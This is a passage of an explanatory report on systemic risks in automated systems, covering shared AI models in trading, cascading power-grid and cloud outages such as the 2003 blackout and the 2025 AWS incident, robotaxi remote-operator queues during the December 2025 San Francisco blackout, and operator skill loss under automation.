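In 2026, attention shifted towards AI agents and cyberattacks. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) describes scenario analysis and simulations at the Bank, which is also working with other countries to understand how AI agents might affect trading. According to a news report carried by Euronext, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, warned in the June speech *Agents of change* (2026) that agents could make volatility worse in a crisis if they respond similarly to the same triggers. The report adds that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, though this could change quickly. In August, Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB (2026), called the effect of the most advanced AI models on cyber risk the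 most immediate concern, and stressed the importance of resilience at service providers that many firms share.

The mechanisms in these warnings are plausible, and the CrowdStrike outage shows that a shared supplier can disrupt many firms at once. But neither is evidence that shared learned models have already caused a market crash.

### Whether trading models follow the herd

Herding means ignoring one's own information to follow others. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) describes how Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a classic experiment on financial professionals, using language models as the traders instead. Each trader received a private signal and could either act on it or follow the others.

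| | Language models | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the private signal | 61–97% | 46–51% |
| Decisions that were part of a herd | 0–9% | About 20% |

The models herded less than the people did. When the researchers instructed them to maximise profit, they began to herd in some of the cases where it was profitable, though not in most. They also made more unprofitable herd trades than before. The tendency to herd therefore depends partly on the instructions, which the firm using the model writes.

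This result is reassuring about imitation but less so about common-cause error. In the experiment, traders who followed their own signals acted on separate information. In a real market, firms might give the same model the same news and prices, and their trades could then be almost identical even if no model imitated another.

### What follows when many agents share a model

Nagaraj and Lee, who both work in the US Federal Reserve System, also develop a mathematical theory of large groups of AI agents built on a common model. One of their theorems concerns the average loss per agent in the worst cases. Let p be the chance of a shared failure, M the loss it causes each agent, and μ the average loss from separate failures. As the number of agents grows, the average loss in the worst fraction q of cases approaches

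M · p/q + μ

provided that p is no larger than q. Suppose separate failures cost each agent 0.5% of its money on average, and a shared flaw has a 0.2% chance of wiping out all of them. The expected loss is only 0.7%, but the average loss in the worst 1% of cases is 20.5%, however many agents there are. Without the shared flaw, it would approach 0.5%. These are the same probabilities as in the earlier example of 100 substations whose models share a flaw.

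The theorem is correct, but most of its conclusion is already in its assumptions, since averaging cannot remove a loss that every agent suffers at once. Its practical importance depends on the sizes of p and M, which the monograph does not estimate. Nagaraj and Lee state that all their numbers are illustrative. The result also depends on how many agents share the flaw. If only a tenth of the agents used the flawed model, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases would fall from 20.5% to 2.5%.

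A stronger claim in the monograph is that monitoring cannot reduce this shared risk when the harm is irreversible. The proof assumes that monitoring acts only after the harmful action, so it does not cover a check that stops an order before it reaches the market.

Another theorem covers agents that respond to one another, so that each agent's loss includes a fraction λ of the other agents' average loss. This multiplies the group's average loss by 1/(1 − λ), so λ = 0.5 doubles it. If λ is constant and there is no shared shock, the average loss of a very large group rises but stays predictable.

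The result changes if λ rises in a crisis. Suppose the agents share no model and each has separate losses averaging 0.5%. If λ is 0.2 in normal conditions and 0.8 in the worst 1% of cases, the group's average loss rises from 0.6% to 2.5% in those cases. Using different models would not prevent this, because the shared risk comes from how the agents react to one another. Dividing them into groups would help only if the groups faced independent conditions, which they would not in a market-wide crisis.

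Nagaraj and Lee call the rise of λ under stress a conjecture and note that no experiment has tested it. The theorem would apply equally to human traders who follow one another more closely in a panic. To show that AI agents make markets riskier in this way, researchers would have to find that λ rises more for the agents than for the people they replace.

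## How a local failure becomes a cascade

In a cascade, each failure makes further failures more likely, often because the remaining parts have to take over from the failed ones. Systems that share a flaw can also fail at the same moment without affecting one another, which is not a cascade.

### Load that moves to the remaining parts

Suppose five power lines carry equal shares of a city's electricity, and each line trips (disconnects itself) if its load exceeds its rating. If every line carries 79% of its rating and one fails, the other four carry 98.75% each and the city keeps its power. If every line carries 81%, the other four would have to carry 101.25% each after the failure. When one of them trips, the remaining three would have to carry 135% each, and soon all the lines have tripped.

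The lines appear to work equally well at 79% and 81% load until one of them fails. Grid operators therefore aim for N−1 security, meaning the grid can lose any single component without overloading the rest. In the example, this requires a load of at most 80% per line. Surviving two failures at once would require a limit of 60%, and the unused capacity costs money even when nothing fails.

### The branching ratio

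The branching ratio, r, is the average number of further failures that each failure causes. One initial failure causes r more on average, these cause r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the average total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

Let r be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. At r = 0.8, an initial failure leads to an average total of 5 failures, including itself. At r = 0.95, it leads to 20. If r is 1 or more, the average total has no limit, and a cascade can continue until every part of the system has failed.

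A small loss of slack therefore matters most when r is already close to 1. Raising r by 0.04 increases the average total from 2 to 2.2 if r starts at 0.5, from 5 to 6.3 if it starts at 0.8, and from 20 to 100 if it starts at 0.95.

The next table uses a Poisson distribution for the number of further failures, which suits cases where each failure has many small, independent chances of causing another.

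| Branching ratio | Average total | Initial failures that cause no others | Cascades of 100 or more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | Practically none |
| 0.8 | 5 | 45% | 0.14% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 1.7% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39% | 4.1% |

Large cascades are almost 30 times as common at 0.95 as at 0.8, but the share of failures that cause no others differs by only six percentage points. An engineer who tracked only that share would need hundreds of incidents to tell the two systems apart.

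In real grids, each outage seems to cause well under one further outage on average. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) reports a ratio of 0.28 for transmission lines, so an event that starts with one outage averages about 1.4 in total, including the first. Even so, 0.7% of the recorded events involved ten or more outages. Some events began with several lines failing at once, and the ratio was probably above average in some conditions.

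Engineers can estimate the ratio without waiting for large blackouts. According to *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014), they need only a fairly small set of outages, and they can use the estimate to predict the distribution of cascade sizes. But the estimate reflects the slack the grid had when engineers collected the data. If operators later run the lines closer to their limits, the true ratio may rise well before the estimate does.

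### The blackout of 14 August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the northeastern and midwestern United States and Ontario lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. That afternoon, both FirstEnergy and MISO, the regional coordinator that was supposed to warn it of dangerous conditions, had a false picture of the grid.

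MISO relied on a state estimator, a program that combines measurements with a mathematical model of the network to calculate voltages and power flows. A second program used the results to test which single failures would overload other equipment. At about 12:15, the estimator's results stopped matching the measurements because its model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst corrected this but forgot to turn the estimator's automatic runs back on, then went to lunch. By the time MISO noticed, at about 14:40, another line had tripped, and the estimator failed again because the model still included that line. MISO had no working analysis until 15:41.

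FirstEnergy's alarm software froze shortly after 14:14. The company's operators did not know this and so took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. When the main alarm server failed at 14:41, a backup server took over the frozen program and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server and believed they had solved the problem, but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working.

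Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines touched overgrown trees and tripped while loaded to 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings. Their load moved to other lines, as in the five-line example. Losing the second line, for instance, raised the load on the third from 82% to 120% of its normal rating. Smaller lines then became overloaded, sagged and began to trip.

Neighbouring grid operators and power plants phoned FirstEnergy about the trouble, but its operators discounted the calls because their own screens showed no problem. At 16:05:57, another major line, Sammis-Star, tripped because its protective relay treated the high current and low voltage as a short circuit. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

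The Task Force concluded that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line tripped could have averted the blackout. That was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load at the time, while the blackout affected 61,800 megawatts. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for disconnecting demand, and its operators did not know they needed to do it.

*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, attributes the blackout to decisions and omissions by people and organisations, not to events such as the alarm failure. This limits how much of the blackout can be blamed on a wrong model. Correct software would not have kept trees away from the power lines, and FirstEnergy's neighbours received accurate data about its grid throughout.

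The blackout illustrates two ways a model of a grid can fail, although it did not involve a learned model. The state estimator could not find a solution that fitted the measurements, so MISO could tell that something was wrong. Another MISO tool kept producing results from outdated data. It treated the first major line as still in service and so failed to predict the next overload. A learned estimator could easily fail in the second way, because a neural network usually produces an answer for any input. The blackout cannot show whether learned estimators would fail this way more often than conventional software.

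### Networks that fail in turn

Power stations need communication networks for their control, and those networks need electricity. In Italy's 2003 blackout, power failures disrupted communications, which made the power failures worse, according to the review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020).

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009) models mathematically how a local failure becomes a cascade. In the model, each power station depends on one computer in the communication network, and each computer depends on one power station. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network.

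Suppose some power stations fail. Their computers shut down, which cuts other computers off from the main cluster. The power stations that depend on those computers then fail too and split the power network further. Failures spread back and forth between the two networks until they stop or almost no working parts are left.

If the links in each network are random and each part has k of them on average, the share of parts that still work at the end, S, satisfies one of these equations:

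- One network alone: S = p · (1 − e^(−kS))
- Two interdependent networks: S = p · (1 − e^(−kS))²

p is the share of parts that survive the initial failure, and the bracket is the chance that a part has a link to the surviving cluster. The second equation squares the bracket because a part and its partner both need such a link. With k = 4, the equations give these results.

| Parts that survive the initial failure | Still working: one network alone | Still working: two interdependent networks |
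|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 84% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |

When the share that survives the initial failure falls from 62% to 61%, a single network loses one more percentage point, but the interdependent pair collapses completely. *Simultaneous first and second order percolation transitions in interdependent networks* (2012) describes how the number of rounds in the cascade grows without limit as the initial damage approaches this threshold for collapse, with a long plateau in the middle. A collapse can therefore seem to be slowing down when it will in fact continue.

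The abrupt collapse requires strong coupling. The review *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) reports that the decline becomes gradual when a small enough fraction of parts depends on the other network. Backup batteries at communication sites could have this effect until they run out. Real networks also have planned layouts rather than random links, so the table's exact threshold doesn't apply to any particular grid.

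### Failures that outlast their trigger

A system can also stay down after the original problem is gone. Suppose a computer service can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. A temporary fault cuts its capacity to 600, so some requests time out and the users' software sends them again. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which these retries double the load to 1,400. When the fault ends and capacity returns to 1,000, the service is still overloaded, which causes more timeouts and retries.

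*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a general framework for these failures and noted that nothing in a system's past indicates that they are possible. A simulation in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) shows why normal operation can be a poor guide to the risk. The simulated server could handle 10 requests per second and normally received 5. Requests timed out after 5 seconds, and users' software retried them up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests per second for ten minutes, then returned it to 5.

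The server recovered when its queue could hold 35 requests, but not in the remaining 30 minutes when the queue could hold 150. At 10 requests per second, a request joining a full queue of 150 waits 15 seconds, so it times out before the server reaches it. The server then spends its time on requests that have already timed out, while retries can raise the load from 5 to as much as 30 requests per second. With a full queue of 35, the wait is only 3.5 seconds. The queue limit makes no visible difference in normal operation because the queue is almost empty.

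To restore the system, operators may have to turn away users it could normally serve. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulated a similar server that normally received 9.5 requests per second and could handle 10. Its queue was still full 600 seconds after a 200-second surge. Without retries, a queue of 100 would have emptied in about 200 seconds. Cutting the load to 8 requests per second brought a quick recovery.

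Huang and colleagues found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations by searching public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of them, and outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours. These figures cover only failures serious enough for a public report, so they cannot show how common metastable failures are.

Such failures can take forms other than overload. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces them to parts that are each stable alone but destabilise one another, like the two rooms that share cool air. In one incident at a gaming platform, the number of active servers kept swinging up and down. The paper's remedies for retry storms include handling new requests before retries, which can prevent the failure without reducing the number of users.

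### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, automated software at Amazon Web Services (AWS) deleted all the network addresses in Northern Virginia for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how this happened.

One program made plans listing the database's current addresses, and three copies of a second program put the plans into effect. One copy was unusually slow. It checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it finished, another copy installed a much newer plan. The slow copy then overwrote that plan with its old one. The other copy ran a routine clean-up and deleted the old plan, which was now in use, so every address was removed. The software could not repair the empty record, so engineers had to.

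The deletion took effect at 11:48 p.m., and engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. The disruption continued until 2:20 p.m., so about 12 of its 14½ hours came after they had fixed the original fault.

Much of the delay involved EC2, which rents out virtual servers. EC2's management software needs a current lease, a kind of registration, on each physical server before it can start new virtual ones there. Many leases had expired while the database was unreachable. The software tried to renew them, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS describes this as "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established recovery procedure. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting new work and restarting the management computers, which cleared the queues. The software had restored all leases by 5:28 a.m.

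New virtual servers could then start, but a backlog delayed their network connections. Automatic health checks tested some of them too early and removed healthy equipment from service. When the next check succeeded, they put it back. These repeated changes overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic failover, a switch away from equipment that seemed to have failed. The failover removed still more capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned it off, and the connection errors stopped.

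Removing a server that fails its health check makes sense when one server is broken, but it can do harm when many healthy servers fail the check for the same reason. AWS has since said it will limit how much capacity a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover.

As in the 2003 blackout, the trouble did not begin with a learned model. A learned health monitor that made the same mistake and had the same power to remove servers would have done the same damage. It might have avoided the mistake if its training data had included outages in which the checks were unreliable, but such outages are rare. The incident is evidence about automated repair, but it can't show whether a learned monitor would have done better or worse.

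### Where learned models come in

A learned forecaster can increase a system's slack or help operators use it up. Suppose a load above 80% on the five lines would leave the city vulnerable to a single failure. The operators' forecasts have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so they plan for a load of 70%. If the errors are normally distributed, the load exceeds 80% about 2.3% of the time.

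A learned forecaster now reduces the standard deviation to 3 points. If the operators keep planning for 70%, the load exceeds 80% only about 0.04% of the time. They could instead plan for 74%, carry more power over the same lines and accept the original 2.3% risk. But if both forecasters underestimate the load by 8 points in an unusual heatwave, it would reach 78% under the old plan and 82% under the new one, so the failure of one line would black out the city only under the new plan.

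Operators have a financial reason to use up spare capacity. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests per second. Adding a cache, which stores recent answers and handles 90% of requests, lets the system serve 3,000. This is much more efficient, but if the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle. Operators made such choices long before they used machine learning, so a learned forecaster would add to an existing tendency.

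A learned load balancer, which decides where to send requests, or a learned dispatcher, which decides which power plants to run, can also use up slack if its training rewards only everyday performance. Brooker (2021) warns that adding retries can lower the daily error rate while making a system more likely to turn a small outage into a retry storm. An automated tuner that minimised daily errors could add retries and create the same risk. A load balancer trained to prefer servers that respond quickly might send more traffic to a broken one that rejects every request immediately.

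*SoK*, a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), lists shared models, data flows and optimisation loops among the ways failures could spread from one system to another. The review is qualitative and does not measure how often this happens. To measure a model's net effect on a grid, researchers would need to compare how close equipment ran to its limits, and how often overloads spread, before and after operators adopted the model.

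Models can also help people recognise a coming overload. *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems* (Liu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much one agent's large deviation should raise the estimated risk for the others. For example, if two agents' deviations are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, each has a 0.27% chance of being more than three standard deviations from the mean. If one is exactly three standard deviations off, the other's chance rises to about 4%. The calculation assumes a simple linear system with known delays and noise, and a grid in trouble may not fit those assumptions.

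Some practical evidence of earlier warning comes from data centres, though it concerns system design rather than live control. Alvaro and colleagues fitted a mathematical model of queues and retries to data from short simulations. In their experience with a large cloud provider, engineers could use such models to find and reproduce metastable failures within hours instead of weeks. Learning from the simulation data alone, without the mathematical model, performed poorly.

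## How much time an operator has to intervene

A warning is useful only if the operator, the person who supervises an automated loop, can act on it in time. The time budget runs from the first sign of a problem to the last moment at which intervention still works. Within that period, the operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and do it.

### Four steps against a growing error

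Suppose a learned controller lets a car drift, and the car's distance from its proper path doubles every 2 seconds. The driver can first see the drift at 10 centimetres and can no longer correct it beyond 80, so the time budget is three doublings, or 6 seconds. A driver who notices at 20 centimetres has 4 seconds left, which is enough if understanding, deciding and acting take 1 second each. If the drift doubled every second, the same driver would have only 2 seconds left and would act too late.

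Closer attention gains an operator less time when the loop is fast. An operator who notices the drift when it is half as large always has one more doubling time to intervene, which is 2 seconds in the slow case and 1 second in the fast one.

In the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operators had about an hour between the first major line failure and the loss of the Sammis-Star line, but their alarms had frozen and they didn't recognize the problem in time to intervene. The collapse that followed took about seven minutes. Trading programs make trades in a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to review each one, so a person can supervise these programs only by changing their limits or switching them off.

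### Takeover times in cars

Driving researchers often measure the four steps together as takeover time, which runs from a car's request for the driver to take control until the driver does. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 drivers in a simulator and prompted them to take over when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when the drivers had been monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading a magazine. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

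At 30 metres per second, a car travels 138 metres in 4.6 seconds. That is farther than the gaps of about 31 to 81 metres that the commercial cruise-control systems described earlier keep at that speed.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from the automation. Drivers respond faster when the situation is urgent and more slowly when they are holding a device such as a phone. At 108 km/h, a car travels 81 metres in 2.7 seconds, so it has to do its own emergency braking.

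A driver who has taken the wheel may not be in full control yet. In the simulator study *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

Takeover times could well be longer on real roads, because people in an experiment expect a takeover request, while drivers who have come to trust a system may pay less attention. The spread of takeover times matters as much as the average, because if a car gives its driver only the median time, half of all drivers will take over too late.

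### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

Operators in a control room may have to deal with many warnings at once. On 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, alarms then came faster than one every two to three seconds for several hours. During this time, several operators failed to notice liquid building up in a vessel. The vessel eventually overfilled, which led to an explosion. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms.

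The two operators were receiving 25 alarms a minute. If each alarm had taken one operator 10 seconds, they could have dealt with 12 a minute, and the backlog would have grown by 13 every minute. They had to find any alarm that pointed to the vessel among all the others.

The alarm flood was only one of the causes. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary from HSE, Britain's safety regulator, also lists a valve that was shut when the control system showed it as open, and displays that gave no overview of the process. Operators could therefore still have misunderstood the situation even if they had kept up with the alarms. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

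HSE, the regulator, recommends in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that designers set alarm levels so that operators have enough time to respond before the condition gets worse. Checking each alarm separately is not enough, because several can arrive together. An operator with five minutes to make a two-minute response has enough time for that alarm alone, but can run out of time if three others arrive with it.

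### When every machine asks at once

Robotaxis drive themselves in most situations and request advice from a remote operator when their software has low confidence in what to do. One operator can serve many cars because few need help at the same time.

Suppose a company has 3,000 cars on the road, and each sends a request for help every 30 minutes on average, for a total of 100 requests a minute. The company has 70 operators on duty, and each takes 30 seconds to handle a request, so together they can clear 140 a minute. If the cars send requests independently of one another, this seems like plenty of staff, because more than 140 requests will arrive in fewer than 1 minute in 10,000.

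Then something makes every car send requests twice as often. Now 200 requests arrive each minute and the operators still clear 140, so the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait 600/140 minutes, or about 4 minutes and 17 seconds.

| Requests per minute | Waiting after 10 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Practically none | Practically none |
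| 150 | 100 | 43 seconds |
| 200 | 600 | 4.3 minutes |
| 300 | 1,600 | 11.4 minutes |

The ratio of people to machines is the same in every row. That ratio is enough in the first row because the cars need help at different times. A shared trigger removes that advantage, just as a shared flaw removes the advantage of having several monitors. To keep up with 200 requests a minute, the company would need to have 100 operators or cut the time per request to 21 seconds.

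The queue also remains after the surge ends. If requests fall back to 100 a minute after the first ten minutes, the operators can shorten the queue by only 40 requests a minute, so they need another 15 minutes to clear it.

The table is based on a constant request rate. In practice, a car waiting for an answer makes no new requests, so the queue would grow more slowly and eventually level off. At double the usual request rate, it would level off with about 900 of the 3,000 cars stopped.

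Stopped cars can block other cars, which then need an operator's help too. If each request led to 0.4 further requests on average, 120 original requests a minute, which the operators could have handled, would become 120/(1 − 0.4), or 200.

### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, a division of Alphabet, owned many of the city's robotaxis. Waymo (2026) described what happened that evening in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state.

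Some traffic signals went dark as early as noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they had no notable problems for several hours. In some cases, however, a car sends a remote operator a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then waits for the answer. At about 5 p.m., these requests rose well above their usual volume, and answers took longer. Some cars waited at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

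The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's first detailed account. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. A short wait for confirmation is sensible for a single car, but the checks became a problem when many cars needed the same group of people at the same time.

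City officials also had difficulty reaching Waymo. The Voice of San Francisco reported that, at a hearing in March 2026, the head of the Department of Emergency Management testified that staff had called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one staff member had spent 53 minutes on hold. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) identifies this person as a 911 dispatcher. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to take its cars off the roads.

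The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo could have learned of such cases early through the hotline, but the surge in requests had also slowed hotline responses.

### How many cars and how many operators

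Waymo's filing reports 1,593 stops and 829 vehicles that spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., an average of almost two stops per vehicle. SFCTA and KQED both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops. The regulator counts a stop only if it lasts at least 120 seconds and the car cannot proceed without outside help, so the stops total at least 53 hours.

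Waymo says that some of the stops were due to heavy traffic or the behaviour of other drivers rather than dark signals. More than 96% of all the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest, about 60 cases. The company had at first refused to give the number of stalled vehicles, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*.

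KQED makes a similar mistake about the remote staff when it says that Waymo employs 70 operators. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 are on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, so the total staff must be larger. The figure dates from 17 February 2026, so it does not show how many operators were on duty during the blackout, or how many of them were free to help cars in San Francisco. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars, according to SFCTA.

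The queue example is therefore not a reconstruction of that evening. According to Waymo's letter to Congress, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), the average time between a request and an answer is "a matter of seconds", and the cars resolve most requests themselves before anyone answers. Both would make the real system more efficient than the one in the example, but the December delays show that it still had too little capacity.

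At the hearing, a city supervisor, Bilal Mahmood, questioned the use of operators in the Philippines. Waymo's director of product management replied that their location had made no difference during the outage. The company's figures on connection speed support this. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to reach operators in the United States and 250 to reach those abroad, so a question and its answer take about 0.2 seconds longer, which is negligible beside a stop of two minutes or more. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) treats such transmission delays as a safety risk. They may well be one when a car is moving and its surroundings change quickly, but in a blackout the number of operators matters far more.

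### A failure of management or of software

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble.

Waymo attributed the delay to its protocol of getting riders to their destinations rather than canceling trips immediately, and to the utility's overly optimistic estimates of when power would return. Fifty-five minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. In the queue example, the wait grows to more than four minutes within ten minutes.

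Koopman's diagnosis fits the evidence, but the cars' software also mattered, because it determined how often a car asked for confirmation, and fewer requests would have meant a shorter queue. Waymo's handling of the queue may have mattered too. Shortly after the event, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause worse delays than the staff shortage alone would explain. He also pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the first car in a line has to move before the rest can, answering requests in order of arrival wastes time on cars that cannot use the advice.

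Two rail systems, BART and Muni, also cut service that evening, and dark signals cause jams among human drivers too, so it is unclear how much the stopped robotaxis added. But each human taxi driver can decide alone whether to cross a dark intersection, so a thousand hesitant drivers do not have to wait for the same few dozen people.

### Changes since the blackout

Waymo's filing describes two technical changes. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, which should help the company notice a problem sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. At the hearing, the company said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers.

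The second change shortens the queue by removing some human checks, so more depends on the car's decisions at dark signals. This is reasonable if operators nearly always approved the car's plan. Senator Markey's office had asked how often human advice changes a car's plan, but Waymo gave no figure in its reply. All seven companies the office wrote to, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Without such figures, outsiders cannot judge how useful the checks are or how many operators a fleet needs.

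A state law was due to require, by July 2026, that first responders be able to reach a human operator within 30 seconds. In May 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. In August, they approved its expansion to more of California (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the December blackout, but the staff ruled that the objection was outside the scope of their review. They assessed Waymo's written safety plan, while the Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for how the cars behave on the road.

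The closest thing to a later test came on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. Some had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Many people nearby lost mobile phone service. Koopman commented that a car without a connection cannot get help, and that even with a connection, a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 cars at once. The incident shows that many cars could still get stuck together, but it did not test the changes for dark signals.

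A recall in November 2026 is more relevant to blackouts. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the cars had trouble at intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. Police directed traffic this way during the December blackout, and a car that treats such an intersection as a four-way stop may go when an officer wants it to wait. Marking the region as blacked out would not solve this and could make it worse if the car asks for help less often. Waymo is correcting the fault with a software update.

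Regulators could test the company's response without waiting for another blackout. A paper co-written by the law professor Matthew Wansley, quoted in Smart Cities Dive, proposes that they require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies. Such an exercise could measure how fast the queue grows and how long a company takes to suspend its service.

Waymo has since suspended service before an expected emergency. On 18 November 2026, one of its cars stopped in front of floodwater on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Five days later, with more storms on the way, the company paused all service in San Francisco from 4 a.m. (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). An early pause prevents a queue from forming, but it leaves people without rides even if the storm turns out to be mild.

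## How working with a model changes an operator's judgement

Working with a model that is usually correct affects what operators notice, practise and believe, so they can make poor decisions even when they have plenty of time. Researchers described much of this problem long before control loops contained learned models.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) draws on research in process plants and aircraft cockpits to argue that automation can make an operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator then has to watch the automation and take over when it fails, but no longer gets practice from doing the routine work.

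Operators need skill to take over a process. An experienced operator moves it to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. These skills fade without use, especially the sense of how strongly to act and when. An operator who is out of practice misjudges how strongly to act and acts too late, which is equivalent to a wrong *k* and too much delay in the cruise-control example, and may add an oscillation to the original fault.

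Taking over control also requires knowing what the process is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this, but an operator who suddenly has to take over can't do that.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. The automation may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than an operator, the operator can hardly check those decisions as they happen.

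The most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so the training also has to teach general strategies.

Automation can still do more good than harm when it leaves operators out of practice. Suppose a plant's operators face 200 difficult situations a year and mishandle 10 of them (5%). Automation then handles all but 2 correctly, and the operators, now out of practice, mishandle half of those. Mishandled situations fall from 10 a year to 1. The plant is worse off only if that one does more harm than the previous ten together, which is possible if the cases left to people are the most dangerous ones.

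*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. The degree is higher if the automation chooses or carries out actions instead of only presenting information. Higher degrees of automation improved routine performance, but people understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. The analysis summarised results by their statistical significance, so it is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size. Jamieson and Skraaning object that the 18 experiments do not justify conclusions about complex workplaces.

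Fewer studies have measured lost skill directly. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced the system and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

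### Automation bias and reasonable trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite contrary information, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them.

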